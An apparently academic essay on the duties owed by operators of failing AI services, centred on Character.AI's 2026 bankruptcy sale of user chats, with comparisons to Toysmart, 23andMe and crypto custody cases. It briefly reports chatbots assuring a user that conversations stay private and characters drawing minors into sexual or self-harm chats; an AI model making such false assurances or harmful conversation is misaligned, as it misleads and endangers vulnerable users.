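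Users can be entitled to a warning that a service will close without having expected it to last for ever. It is enough that they reasonably expected it not to vanish overnight, and only the operator knew how many months of cash it had left. An operator can object that relying on the service was not reasonable, because any firm may leave a market and everyone knows that start-ups fail, so perhaps people who build their lives around one take the risk themselves. Operators do have a right to leave, but that right does not settle how they may do it. A landlord may also stop letting a flat, but must usually give the tenant notice.

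The same objection creates a puzzle for theories that base obligations on expectations. Scanlon discusses a profligate friend who has broken so many promises to repay loans that nobody believes the next one. On these theories, the friend seems to owe nothing when he borrows again. Encarnacion regards a similar result, that some people cannot make binding promises at all, as a serious fault in Scanlon's theory. For AI services, these theories would imply that a founder whose last three apps disappeared without warning owes less to the users of the fourth. Goodin's account avoids this problem because users who have built their work around the fourth app are vulnerable whatever they think of its founder.

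The third premise, that a sudden stop does harm, is hardest to defend when the service is itself harmful. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes lawsuits against Character.AI by several families, who claim that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. Keeping such a product running may not help its users. This is a good reason not to demand continued service in every case, and sometimes to switch off a dangerous feature immediately. But users are still owed other protections, since those harmed by their dependence on the service still need a gradual end to it, and their chat records may be evidence in a lawsuit.

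Finally, protecting users may be expensive, and a duty to do so might deter new firms. The cost depends on what the duty includes. Suppose an operator has 40,000 users and spends 50 cents a month on computing for each. A month's notice would then cost $20,000 in computing, plus the wages of whoever keeps the service running. An export tool takes a programmer a few weeks to build, or less if the database is designed with export in mind. The cost of continued service has no natural limit, because there is no obvious date for the service to end.

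Even a cost of $20,000 may stop a student from releasing a free app, and large companies could meet heavy duties more easily than newcomers. Imposing the same duties on everyone would therefore be a mistake. A hobby project might owe users an honest description of its prospects and a way to download their records, while a company that markets itself to lonely people or patients owes more. Protection may also help newcomers, since customers have less reason to avoid a small firm if they can leave it safely. It is hard to predict whether this benefit to newcomers would outweigh the burden on them.

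### Insolvency and the timing of the duty

Even if all four premises are true, an operator with no money cannot pay for servers, and it seems pointless to say that someone ought to do something they cannot. Goodin's approach allows for this excuse, and *The Vulnerability Principle* accepts that people who cannot help are, other things being equal, excused.

Whether running out of money excuses an operator depends on when its duty applies. A climbing guide who left the rope at home cannot hold a falling client, but that does not excuse him, because his duty was to pack the rope. Similarly, an operator's main duty is to make arrangements, while it can still afford them, to prevent avoidable serious harm if it later fails. An operator that never makes them has breached this duty before it runs out of money, even though nobody notices until the app stops.

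| Stage | What the operator still controls | What it can reasonably owe users |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent | Its money, staff and contracts | A working export; money or a deposit that will cover an orderly end |
| Cash running out | Some money, and knowledge that users lack | An end to sales of long subscriptions; a closing date that leaves time to move |
| In a court case | Spending that the court permits | Truthful updates; access to records for as long as possible |
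| Nothing left | Almost nothing | Help in proving claims and tracing records |

The period when cash is running out matters most to users and is the hardest for founders. Announcing the danger may drive away the customers or buyer who could have saved the company, so founders who keep quiet may sincerely believe it can survive. Founders can reduce the conflict between warning users and saving the company by choosing a threshold in advance. For example, they might decide to announce a closing date if they have less money than three months of service would cost and no signed funding. They may not get to make that choice if their lender seizes the company's accounts, as Builder.ai's lender did.

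Once a company has failed, helping its users leaves less money for its other creditors. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company gave "potential litigation related liabilities" as one reason for its failure. The families suing it may therefore be among the creditors competing for the money.

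Suppose an estate of $20 million owes $50 million, all the creditors rank equally and the case itself costs nothing. Each creditor gets 40 cents on the dollar. If the company spends $500,000 on a notice period, each gets 39 cents. A family with a $2 million claim would lose $20,000 to give strangers time to move their chats, and could reasonably ask why.

The notice period may pay for itself, because a buyer will usually offer more for a running service than for one whose users have left. A lender also has little ground to complain about a reserve that the operator set up openly years before, since it could account for the reserve when it made the loan. An injured family, however, did not choose to become a creditor and could not set its terms. So if money for users would reduce what injured people receive, the claims of the injured should normally come first, except where a short notice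 period protects other users from comparable harm. Another reason to make arrangements early is that a trustee can often recover money that a company gave away when it was already insolvent, so a reserve that the founders set up in the last month may go to the creditors anyway.

### Who bears the duty

The duty to users falls on people and companies, although users sometimes speak as if the AI itself owed them something, for instance that a companion should not abandon a person who loves it. A companion app cannot save money, renew a cloud contract or decide when the servers go off, and no court can make it pay. If it generates the sentence "I will always be here for you", that sentence counts as the operator's invitation to rely, because the operator designed the character, chose the model and earned money from the user's trust. Principle F depends on what the promisor intended and knew,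 and philosophers dispute whether a language model intends or knows anything in that sense. Under Principle L, it is enough that the operator was negligent in letting its product make such assurances. Blaming the AI would also let the people who chose the closing date avoid explaining their choice. If AI systems ever acquire duties of their own, these will not cancel the operator's, much as an employee's duties do not cancel the employer's.

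The operator's duty comes first because it invited the reliance, controls the service and knows who its users are. But the operator may soon cease to exist, which raises the question of who else can help. *The Vulnerability Principle* points out that if a passenger stops breathing on a plane, the duty to resuscitate them falls more heavily on people with the training than on a philosopher without it. The parties around a failed operator also differ in what they can do.

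The company's directors know how much cash is left and choose when to stop. They can fairly be held responsible for misleading users about the company's prospects, or for spending the last of its money on advertising for new subscribers. They should not have to pay for servers out of their own savings, because limited liability exists to let people start risky businesses without the danger of losing their homes. Directors' legal duties are mostly to people other than users. The UK Supreme Court held in 2022 that directors must consider creditors' interests once insolvency is probable, which helps users only to the extent that they are creditors. British directors who keep trading after they should have seen that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency may have to contribute to its debts. This rule gives them a reason to stop sooner, but not to warn users.

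Investors and lenders have usually promised users nothing and may not know what the product does for users. Holding a few shares should not create a duty. But an investor who sits on the board and refuses the last round of funding has real power over how the service ends, and could insist from the beginning that the company keep enough money to close in an orderly way. A lender has similar power when it seizes the company's accounts. Viola Credit was probably enforcing a right it had bargained for when it seized Builder.ai's cash, but a lender could still agree in the loan contract to leave a small, fixed sum for returning customers' work.

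A successor owes users more the more it takes over. A buyer that acquires the accounts and stored conversations gains the same power over users that the old operator had, so on Goodin's view it also acquires the responsibility, even if the sale contract excludes the old operator's promises. It does not have to run the service forever, but it should give notice before ending it, and it has no more right to exploit the conversations than the seller had. If it tells users that their companions are safe, it has itself invited them to rely on it. HP did not take over Humane's AI Pin customers, so the case that it owed them anything is weaker. Humane was better placed to protect them, because it could set aside part of the sale price for refunds.

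The cloud host deals with the operator and may know nothing about its users. Under Goodin's principle, it still has a modest duty to them, because for a few weeks it may be the only party able to save their files. Keeping disks for another month costs little, whereas running a model for millions of non-paying users could cost a great deal, so the host might owe storage but not free computing. It also cannot simply hand over files to people who ask, because the list linking names to accounts is in the operator's database. A workable duty is therefore to delay deletion until a trustee, a successor or another authorised person can sort out the records.

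The state has no special history with the users, but it can do things that nobody else can, such as making rules that bind operators before they fail and funding care for patients whose therapy program has closed. Goodin regards state welfare services as morally on a par with what people do for family and friends, so he would not treat this help as charity. The state should not rescue every failed service, though, because operators would then have little reason to put money aside, and taxpayers would be covering a risk from which founders and investors had hoped to profit. Public money is easiest to justify for users whose health or safety is in danger and whom nobody else can help in time.

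## Character.AI: users in a Chapter 11 sale

Most of the parties that might owe users something have taken a position in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Character Technologies, the California company behind the app, filed its petition in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Judge Brendan Shannon is hearing the case, number 26-11603. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

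In its announcement, the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits, and told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Koebler adds that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without legal trouble. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as The News International reports, or about 70 cents for each of its 12 million monthly users. A buyer that cannot close that gap will eventually be in the same position.

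The company, which had warned users that the platform would close without a buyer, expected to complete a sale by early December.

### 163 million users and a blog post

On 13 October the company filed its first-day motions, the requests a bankrupt company makes at once so that it can keep operating. In one of them it proposed to notify users through blog posts and links in the app instead of the formal notice that creditors receive. It did not believe that past and present users were creditors, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*. In a footnote it put their number at about 163 million and added that even emailing them all would be "cost-prohibitive".

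That number covers everyone worldwide who has ever used the platform. It is far larger than the 12 million who use it each month or the 21 million US accounts that later became the focus of the dispute.

Being a creditor matters because creditors can object to a sale and usually vote on a final plan. The company is probably right that most users are not creditors, since they chatted for free. Paying subscribers could have claims, but the company avoided most of these by keeping subscriptions active. It also said it intended to warn subscribers before any change to paid features.

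Users who were harmed and have not yet sued are a harder case, because they may have claims that neither they nor the company has identified. Failing to notify them properly can also hurt a buyer. General Motors sold its business in 2009 "free and clear" of old claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York nevertheless let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches pursue the new company, because the old one had known of the fault and had not given them proper notice of the sale. The ruling does not bind a Delaware court, but it gives a buyer that wants protection from claims over past chats some reason to want users notified of the sale.

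Cost is a weak argument against emailing users. Bulk email services charge around ten cents per thousand messages, so one email to 163 million addresses would cost roughly $16,000. A court-appointed noticing agent would charge more, and many of the addresses must no longer work, but the company could have emailed only people who had logged in during the past year. The genetic testing company 23andMe emailed its customers about the deadline for claims in its 2025 bankruptcy.

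Another motion did more for users than any notice could. The company asked permission to pay up to $2.5 million, about nine days of its losses, in old bills to the suppliers that host its data and help run and police the platform. Ordinarily such bills must wait with other creditors' claims, and the automatic stay does not require a supplier with no continuing contract to take on new work. The company told the court that it could not replace these suppliers and that losing them could mean losing the data. Paying them keeps everybody's chats in existence long enough for a court to decide what happens to them.

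### Disney's licence and the search for an operator

The company entered bankruptcy with one offer, from Disney. In a section 363 sale, the seller often signs up an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose price sets the minimum for the auction and who normally receives a fee if someone else wins. Disney offered $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. A non-exclusive licence lets whoever owns the technology keep using it and license it to others. The offer did not include the app or the chats.

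In 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a legal letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters without permission. By 18 September 2026, more than three weeks before the petition, the two companies had signed an agreement on transition services, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney's money would help creditors but would not keep the service running. If no other bidder had come forward, users would have lost the platform while its technology remained in use elsewhere, much as Humane's customers did.

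The states complained that, under the terms, Disney would keep the company's former chief executive and staff even if it lost the auction, and would also collect a $700,000 fee (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*). The judge indicated at a hearing on 30 October that he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November.

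For everything outside Disney's licence, the company published a 48-page standard contract with the price and the list of assets left blank. The buyer would take the assets as they were, and investigations by attorneys general would not count as an adverse event that would let the buyer withdraw. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, the contract included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set in October for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data.

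### Smirks and Pangs

On 14 November the company named its opening bidder for the rest of the business, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the package included the app, the AI models, the chats and the accounts through which the app sold advertising.

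The bidder had existed for one day. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that it registered in Delaware on 13 November, and that on 19 November Character.AI asked the court for permission to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Fund I, a venture fund that wholly owns the bidder and is managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors. Setting up a new company for one purchase is common in bankruptcy sales and suggests nothing improper by itself, but it leaves users with no record by which to judge the new owner.

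The signed contract, dated 16 November, says much more about users than the template did. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), Rijo picks out the terms that matter:

- Character.AI makes statements to the buyer about users' privacy consents, its age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general. These statements lapse when the sale closes.
- The buyer needs a court order that transfers chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
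- The order must find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with the platform before the closing.
- The order must not place obligations on the buyer that it has not accepted.

The contract's statements about privacy protect the buyer, which could refuse to complete the purchase if they proved false. Users are not parties to the contract and could not enforce these statements even before they lapse. Since the buyer accepts no privacy or safety rules after closing, any such rules have to come from the court's order or general law.

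The auction was due on 1 December, and the company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Immersive Holdings will be entitled to buy the platform if the deal collapses. Disney won its licence at the original $20 million, so neither opening bidder collects a fee for losing. The sale includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure but excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

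As of 6 December 2026, both sales still need the judge's approval. The hearing, originally set for 3 and 4 December, is now set for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to close the sales around 31 December.

### How the Bankruptcy Code treats a privacy promise

A company that has promised not to share personal information can still sell it in bankruptcy if it meets the conditions Congress added to section 363(b)(1) in 2005.

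1. A bankrupt company needs the court's approval, after notice and a hearing, to sell anything outside its ordinary business.
2. The judge looks at the privacy policy in force on the day the case began. If it did not prohibit the company from passing personal information to outsiders, this part of the Code adds nothing, and the company can sell the records like its other assets.
3. If the policy did prohibit it, the company may still make a sale that is consistent with the policy. Many policies forbid selling data in general but allow its transfer to whoever buys the business, and a sale under such a clause can pass at this step.
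4. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, the court must order the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing.
5. The judge may then approve the sale after considering its facts, circumstances and conditions, and finding that nobody has shown that it would break some other law.

Under Section 332, the ombudsman is an independent person who may speak at the hearing and advise the judge on the privacy policy, what consumers could lose or gain, and alternatives that would reduce the loss.

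The protection has gaps. No step requires anyone to ask the users, and the last one requires objectors to show that the sale would be illegal. The Code also defines personal information narrowly. It covers names, home and email addresses, telephone numbers, and social security and card numbers. It covers other information that could be used to identify or contact the person only when that information accompanies one of these. A confession in a chat might not count on its own, but the sale links each Character.AI chat to a profile and an IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection.

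Much of the legal dispute is about the second and third steps. Character.AI's privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the company argues that the same policy already allows the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and asked on 27 October for an ombudsman.

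The Trustee also pointed out that when a user asked whether a conversation was private, a chatbot answered, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). Section 363(b)(1) applies when a company "discloses to an individual a policy" against transfer, and it does not say that the policy must be a document. If a generated sentence can disclose a policy, the company can rely much less on its small print. The company would presumably answer that a language model makes up plausible replies and has no authority to set policy. If a court accepted this, users would bear the risk of the product's false statements about what the company does.

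At the hearing on 30 October, the judge did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. The US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson to the role on 18 November (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) presents the appointment as something the states secured. Her remit covers user accounts, chats, sensitive personal information, AI-related assets and the platform's operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). That is broader than section 363(b)(1), which covers only personal information. But she had only thirteen days before the auction and nineteen before the sale hearing.

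### Toysmart and 23andMe

Congress wrote these rules because of Toysmart.com, an online toy retailer majority-owned by Disney that had promised customers it would never share their information with a third party. Toysmart closed in May 2000 and advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement under which Toysmart could sell the list only with the whole website, to a buyer in a related business that would follow the existing privacy policy. Many states thought this too lenient, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve the terms while there was no buyer. In early 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

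The terms of the Toysmart settlement are a better model for Character.AI than the way the case ended. They allowed the customer records to be transferred only with the business and only to a buyer who accepted the old promises. The list was instead destroyed, which did not hurt the toy buyers, but destroying a companion's memory would hurt the users whom the privacy rule is supposed to protect.

23andMe's 2025 bankruptcy came close to that arrangement. The company held genetic data on about 15 million people. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit headed by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, won the second round of bidding with an offer of $305 million. The drug company Regeneron had won the first round with $256 million. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected, mostly on privacy grounds. Before and during the hearing, many of them settled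 or said they would not actively oppose the sale, according to the ruling by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri.

TTAM made substantial concessions to the objectors. It agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policies, let customers delete their data and withdraw from research, email customers before the closing, and set up a privacy advisory board. In an unusual structure, 23andMe moved its assets, including the data, into a new subsidiary and then sold the subsidiary, which supported the argument that the data had stayed with the same business. An ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, reviewed the sale, and the judge approved it in June 2025.

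| | Records | Buyer and price | Terms for the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toysmart, 2000–01 | A shop's customer list | A Disney subsidiary, $50,000 | Destroyed |
| 23andMe, 2025 | Genetic data of about 15 million people | TTAM, $305 million | Old policies continue; customers can delete |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Chats and profiles from 21 million US accounts, less those of under-18s | Smirks and Pangs, over $32 million | None accepted in the signed contract; court approval pending |

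The 23andMe case suggests that conditions on a sale come more from bargaining than from the text of the Bankruptcy Code. States objected, and the buyer made promises to get quick approval. Bargaining is harder here because the contract with Smirks and Pangs lets the buyer refuse any order that adds duties it has not accepted. A judge who insisted on protections could therefore lose the buyer and, with it, the service. Two facts reduce that risk. Immersive Holdings is waiting with another offer, and the buyer has already more than doubled its cash bid, adding $14.7 million to secure the app, so it may not walk away over a duty to honour deletion requests.

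### The states' objection and the company's reply

On 14 October, two days after the petition, the states asked that any buyer honour users' earlier choices to opt out, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. They asked the court to refuse the proposed terms, to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and its $350,000 fee, and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

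The most detailed official account is the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). It describes chats about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some with characters posing as therapists or doctors, and chats in which characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations. The company also holds location data and the risk scores it gave to users it had flagged. Under the proposed contract, the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could pass the data to a new owner without telling anyone. The states also complained that Character.AI had told bidders, but not the court, about its safety failures and legal exposure.

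Character.AI replied in its announcement of the auction result that the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption, and that the buyer was committed to high standards of safety and privacy.

The evidence about the buyer's purpose is mixed but favours the company. A buyer that only wanted text to sell would not need 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. However, according to the Illinois Attorney General, the November contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. Keeping the chatbot online takes engineers, but the buyer may well make them offers voluntarily.

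The states' objection still applies if the buyer sincerely intends to run the app, because the contract leaves it free to sell the chats later. If the new owner also lost $8 million a month and gave up after a year, the chats would be among the few things it had left to sell. A second bankruptcy court would look at the privacy policy the new owner had in force on the day it filed, which might by then allow almost anything. A promise in a press release from the seller would do little to help users, but the same promise in the court's sale order would bind the buyer. A buyer that means to keep the promise would lose little by accepting that term.

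Continuity also justifies transferring fewer records than the company claims. The company says that records move so that existing users can keep using them, which is a good reason to move the records of people who still log in. But about 163 million people have used the platform and only about 12 million use it each month, so more than nine in ten have no evident use for a transfer. The estate could hold back inactive accounts, transfer any whose owner returns within, say, six months, and delete the rest, with an exception for records that may be evidence in families' lawsuits against the company. Requiring everyone's consent in advance would work less well, because a dependent user who missed the email might lose his chat history with his companion.

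The exclusion of under-18s may be the clearest concession to the states, which asked for it in a 20 November filing. It also removes the easiest argument that the sale would break another law, because federal law forbids companies to share personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. But the company identifies minors mainly by the age on the account, so a fourteen-year-old who signed up with an adult's birth date may still be included in the sale. The figure of 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors is therefore probably too low. Better age checks could find more of them, but would require collecting more information about everybody.

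Removing children's chats from the sale also does not remove them from the models. Jones, who wants the court to pause the sale, notes that the company trains its models on users' conversations and that models can sometimes reproduce their training data. He adds that the states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data too. He cites two FTC cases as precedents. In 2022 the FTC required the weight-loss company WW and its children's program, Kurbo, to destroy models built with data from children under 13. An earlier FTC order required the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built on users' biometric data.

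That remedy might end the service Character.AI's users are trying to keep, at least until someone trained a clean replacement, whose characters might speak differently. Jones's narrower proposal is easier to accept. Character.AI told its buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The ombudsman could examine those records, and the court could require the buyer to replace the affected models over time while the old ones stay in use. This would prolong the possible harm to children's privacy, and it would be hard to defend if tests showed that the current models repeat children's private conversations.

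A pause would also cost creditors money. At $8 million to $9 million a month, a four-week delay would use up about a third of the winning cash bid.

### What users received

Users received more service than they would have in most failures. By 6 December the platform had stayed open for eight weeks after the petition, subscriptions had continued, and the company had found an operator willing to take over. If the sale closes at the end of December, users will have had about eighty days of service after the petition, close to the notice Anything's customers received. If losses continued at the old rate, operating the company for those eighty days would cost more than $20 million, compared with $44.7 million in cash from the two sales. Users benefited because creditors also wanted a running app to sell. Neither the company nor the buyer has said how long the service will last under its new owner.

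Accounts belonging to users under 18 are an exception and do not move, so these users get the best protection for their records but no continuity. They had already lost open-ended chat in November 2025, but many presumably still have characters and old conversations on the platform. The company did not say in its announcement when they would lose access or when it would delete their data.

The company gave users honest but inadequate notice. Its first announcement warned of a possible closure and told users they could delete their accounts or export their data, but people had to look for it. Someone who had left the app in 2024, after a year of talking to a "therapist" character, had no reason to visit the company's blog and would have learned of the sale from the news, if at all. Such a person has the most to gain from a warning, since they no longer need the service and still have time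 to delete their account.

Users had almost no direct say in the sale. The company's timetable set 18 November as the deadline for objections to a sale, two days after it had filed its signed 60-page contract with Smirks and Pangs and thirteen days before the auction. Two days is little time to review such a contract, even for a lawyer. After the auction, objectors could raise only a few points, such as the conduct of the auction or changes to an opening bidder's contract. It is also unclear whether users who are not creditors may object at all. The Code lets any "party in interest" be heard, and in 2024, in a dispute about an insurer, the Supreme Court read that term broadly to include anyone a case may directly and adversely affect. A user whose intimate chats are for sale could reasonably argue that they qualify.

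The attorneys general spoke for users instead, and their achievements included the appointment of the ombudsman and very probably the exclusion of minors. Their priorities were privacy and the safety of children. They also argued that the platform could not lawfully change hands without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require, and that its business model appeared to be illegal. These are proper concerns for a state, but they differ from those of a man who lives alone and wants his companion to be there in January. Nobody in the case had the job of speaking for him, since the ombudsman's statutory task is privacy and the company's duty is to its estate.

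Control was the weakest of the users' protections. They could delete or export their records before the closing, but the contract gives them no control over whether the records are transferred and no rights against the buyer afterwards. Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says that the buyer would have no obligation to act on requests to delete. That may be an overstatement, because privacy laws in California and a number of other states give residents a right to deletion against companies of a certain size, and a bankruptcy sale does not exempt the buyer from those laws. In states without such a law, deletion could depend on the buyer's willingness to honor the request once the sale closes. Unless the court's order says otherwise, the safe deadline for deleting chats is therefore the closing date, which the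 company announced in a press release about the auction and not in a message to its users.

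## Who owns what users have stored: lessons from failed crypto platforms

A bankrupt company can sell only what belongs to its estate. The dispute over Character.AI's chats has mostly concerned the conditions of a sale, but users could also ask whether the company owned the records. Customers of failed cryptocurrency platforms have asked courts in several countries the same question about their coins. A coin is an entry in a public ledger shared by many computers, and only someone who knows a secret number, the private key, can transfer it. Most customers let a platform hold their keys. If the platform fails, they are like users of a failed AI service, with only an account at a company that controls everything stored in it.

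A customer who deposits coins may give the platform ownership of them in return for a promise to give back the same number later. If the platform fails, the coins belong to its estate and the customer is a creditor, like a bank depositor without deposit insurance. Alternatively, the platform may hold the coins on trust, controlling them but keeping them for the customer's benefit. Its creditors then have no claim on them.

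Suppose a platform holds coins worth 60, owes its customers 100 and owes other creditors 100. It has no other assets, and the insolvency case costs nothing to run. If the platform holds the coins on trust, the customers share the 60 and recover 60 per cent of what they are owed, while the other creditors get nothing. If the coins belong to the estate, the customers and other creditors share the 60 and everybody recovers 30 per cent.

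Customers can usually still claim for what is missing from the trust. Suppose they are owed $100 and the trust holds $60, while the platform has $40 of its own money and owes $100 to others. Customers take the $60 first, then claim the missing $40 alongside the other creditors. The platform's $40 is split across $140 of claims, which pays about 29 cents on the dollar.

| The platform has | Coins held on trust | Coins in the estate |
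|---|---|---|
| 60 in coins | Customers 60%, others 0% | Everyone 30% |
| 60 in coins and 40 of its own | Customers 71%, others 29% | Everyone 50% |

The total is the same in both columns, so whatever a trust gives to customers comes from suppliers, lenders, staff and tax authorities.

### Celsius, Cryptopia and FTX

Celsius Network, an American platform, lent out its customers' coins and paid them regular "rewards". When it filed for Chapter 11 in July 2022, about 600,000 accounts in its Earn programme held coins worth about $4.2 billion. Judge Martin Glenn of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled in January 2023 that the coins belonged to the bankruptcy estate. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets* relied on a clause by which customers granted Celsius "all right and title to such Eligible Digital Assets, including ownership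 rights". The terms also included a warning that customers might have only a creditor's rights if Celsius went bankrupt. In line with these terms, Celsius did not keep Earn coins apart but used them freely to earn returns, as Sidley's *Celsius Bankruptcy Court Confirms That Customer Digital Assets Are Property* (2023) explains.

Customers objected that the terms also described the arrangement as a loan, and that lenders still own what they lend. Glenn answered that a loan would not help them, because someone who lends money without security is also an unsecured creditor. Customers also cited public statements by the chief executive, Alex Mashinsky, but nobody submitted these as evidence, and under New York law such statements cannot change a clear contract. Glenn sympathised with the many customers who had not read the terms, but held that clicking "agree" bound them anyway. He left individual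 customers free to argue later that Celsius had defrauded them.

Celsius added the ownership clause in the fifth version of its terms. It later required existing customers to accept the sixth version in a pop-up window, and suspended the account of anyone who had not accepted it within two weeks. By the time of the hearing, the holders of 99 per cent of Earn assets had accepted that version or a later one.

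Celsius also offered Custody accounts, which paid no rewards and whose terms let customers keep title to their coins. Glenn's Earn ruling did not cover these accounts. In December 2022 he had separately allowed Celsius to return about $44 million in coins that customers had only ever kept in Custody. Customers who had moved coins there from Earn shortly before the bankruptcy were in a weaker position, because a bankruptcy estate can often recover transfers the company made to creditors in the 90 days before filing. Many of them later settled for less than the full amount.

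The New Zealand exchange Cryptopia had much vaguer terms, yet its customers won. It went into liquidation in May 2019, four months after hackers stole coins worth about NZ$30 million. More than 800,000 account holders and 37 other creditors had competing claims to the remaining assets, worth about NZ$170 million. In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia Ltd (in liquidation)*, the judge (Gendall, 2020) first had to decide whether a coin is property, since only property can be held on trust. He found that it is, because a coin is identifiable, can be transferred, lasts until someone spends it, and has a private key that lets its owner exclude other people.

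He then looked for signs that Cryptopia had meant to hold the coins for its customers:

- Its database recorded what each customer held.
- Its accounts listed its own coins as assets and left out the customers' coins.
- It did not trade with the customers' coins.
- From August 2018 its terms expressly mentioned a trust.

The creditors' lawyer argued that, read literally, the trust clause covered only each customer's "entry" in the ledger. Gendall rejected this reading as nonsensical. The lawyer also cited Quoine, a Singapore exchange whose customers had failed to prove that a trust existed. The appeal judges had held that keeping customers' coins separate does not by itself create a trust. Gendall found that case different, partly because Quoine had traded heavily on its own platform and had warned customers that they might lose their assets if it went bankrupt.

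His ruling left the other creditors, who were owed about NZ$12.7 million, with a pool of about NZ$5.4 million, so they would recover less than half. Their lawyer estimated that they would have recovered over 85 per cent if customers and creditors had shared all the assets. Customers did not benefit equally either. Gendall found a separate trust for each currency, and the hackers had reportedly taken all the ether, so people who held only ether stood to get nothing while holders of other coins did well. Repayment was also slow, and the first large distributions came only in late 2024.

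FTX, a much larger exchange, filed for Chapter 11 on 11 November 2022. Its terms stated that customers kept title to their coins, so on paper they were better placed than customers in Celsius's Earn programme. But a title clause is of little use if the company does not hold the assets, and the coins were missing. According to DL News, Steven Coverick of Alvarez & Marsal, which advised the bankrupt company, explained that FTX could not repay customers in crypto because it had never had that crypto.

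FTX's customers therefore had claims for money, and Judge John Dorsey of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware had to decide how much those claims were worth. US bankruptcy law values claims as of the day the company files for bankruptcy, he explains in *In re FTX Trading Ltd*. A bitcoin was worth $16,871 that day and $42,154 around the time he approved the method in early 2024, according to Protos' *FTX customers to be repaid at $16,871 bitcoin prices*.

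DL News reported that 98 per cent of FTX's creditors would receive 119 per cent of their claims. For one bitcoin that is about $20,076, which would have bought less than half a bitcoin at the early 2024 price. The court approved the repayment plan in October 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024) described it as full repayment, which it was in dollars. Valuing every claim on the same date treats all creditors alike and would have favoured customers if prices had fallen, but it does not return what they deposited.

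### Repairing the law

Legislators and regulators have since tried to settle these questions in advance. Most US states have now enacted the new Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that each state adopts for itself. The article covers digital records that one person can exclusively control, meaning that the person can benefit from the record, stop others from doing so and pass these powers on. Someone who buys such a record in good faith and takes control of it generally owns it free of earlier claims. This rule makes coins easier to trade and to lend against, but it does little to protect customers of a dishonest platform, because if the platform sells their coins to an innocent buyer, the buyer may be able to keep them.

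Segregation rules, which require a platform to keep customers' assets apart from its own, protect customers more directly. New York's financial regulator issued such guidance in January 2023. The European Union's crypto regulation goes further and prevents a custodian's creditors from claiming coins it holds for customers.

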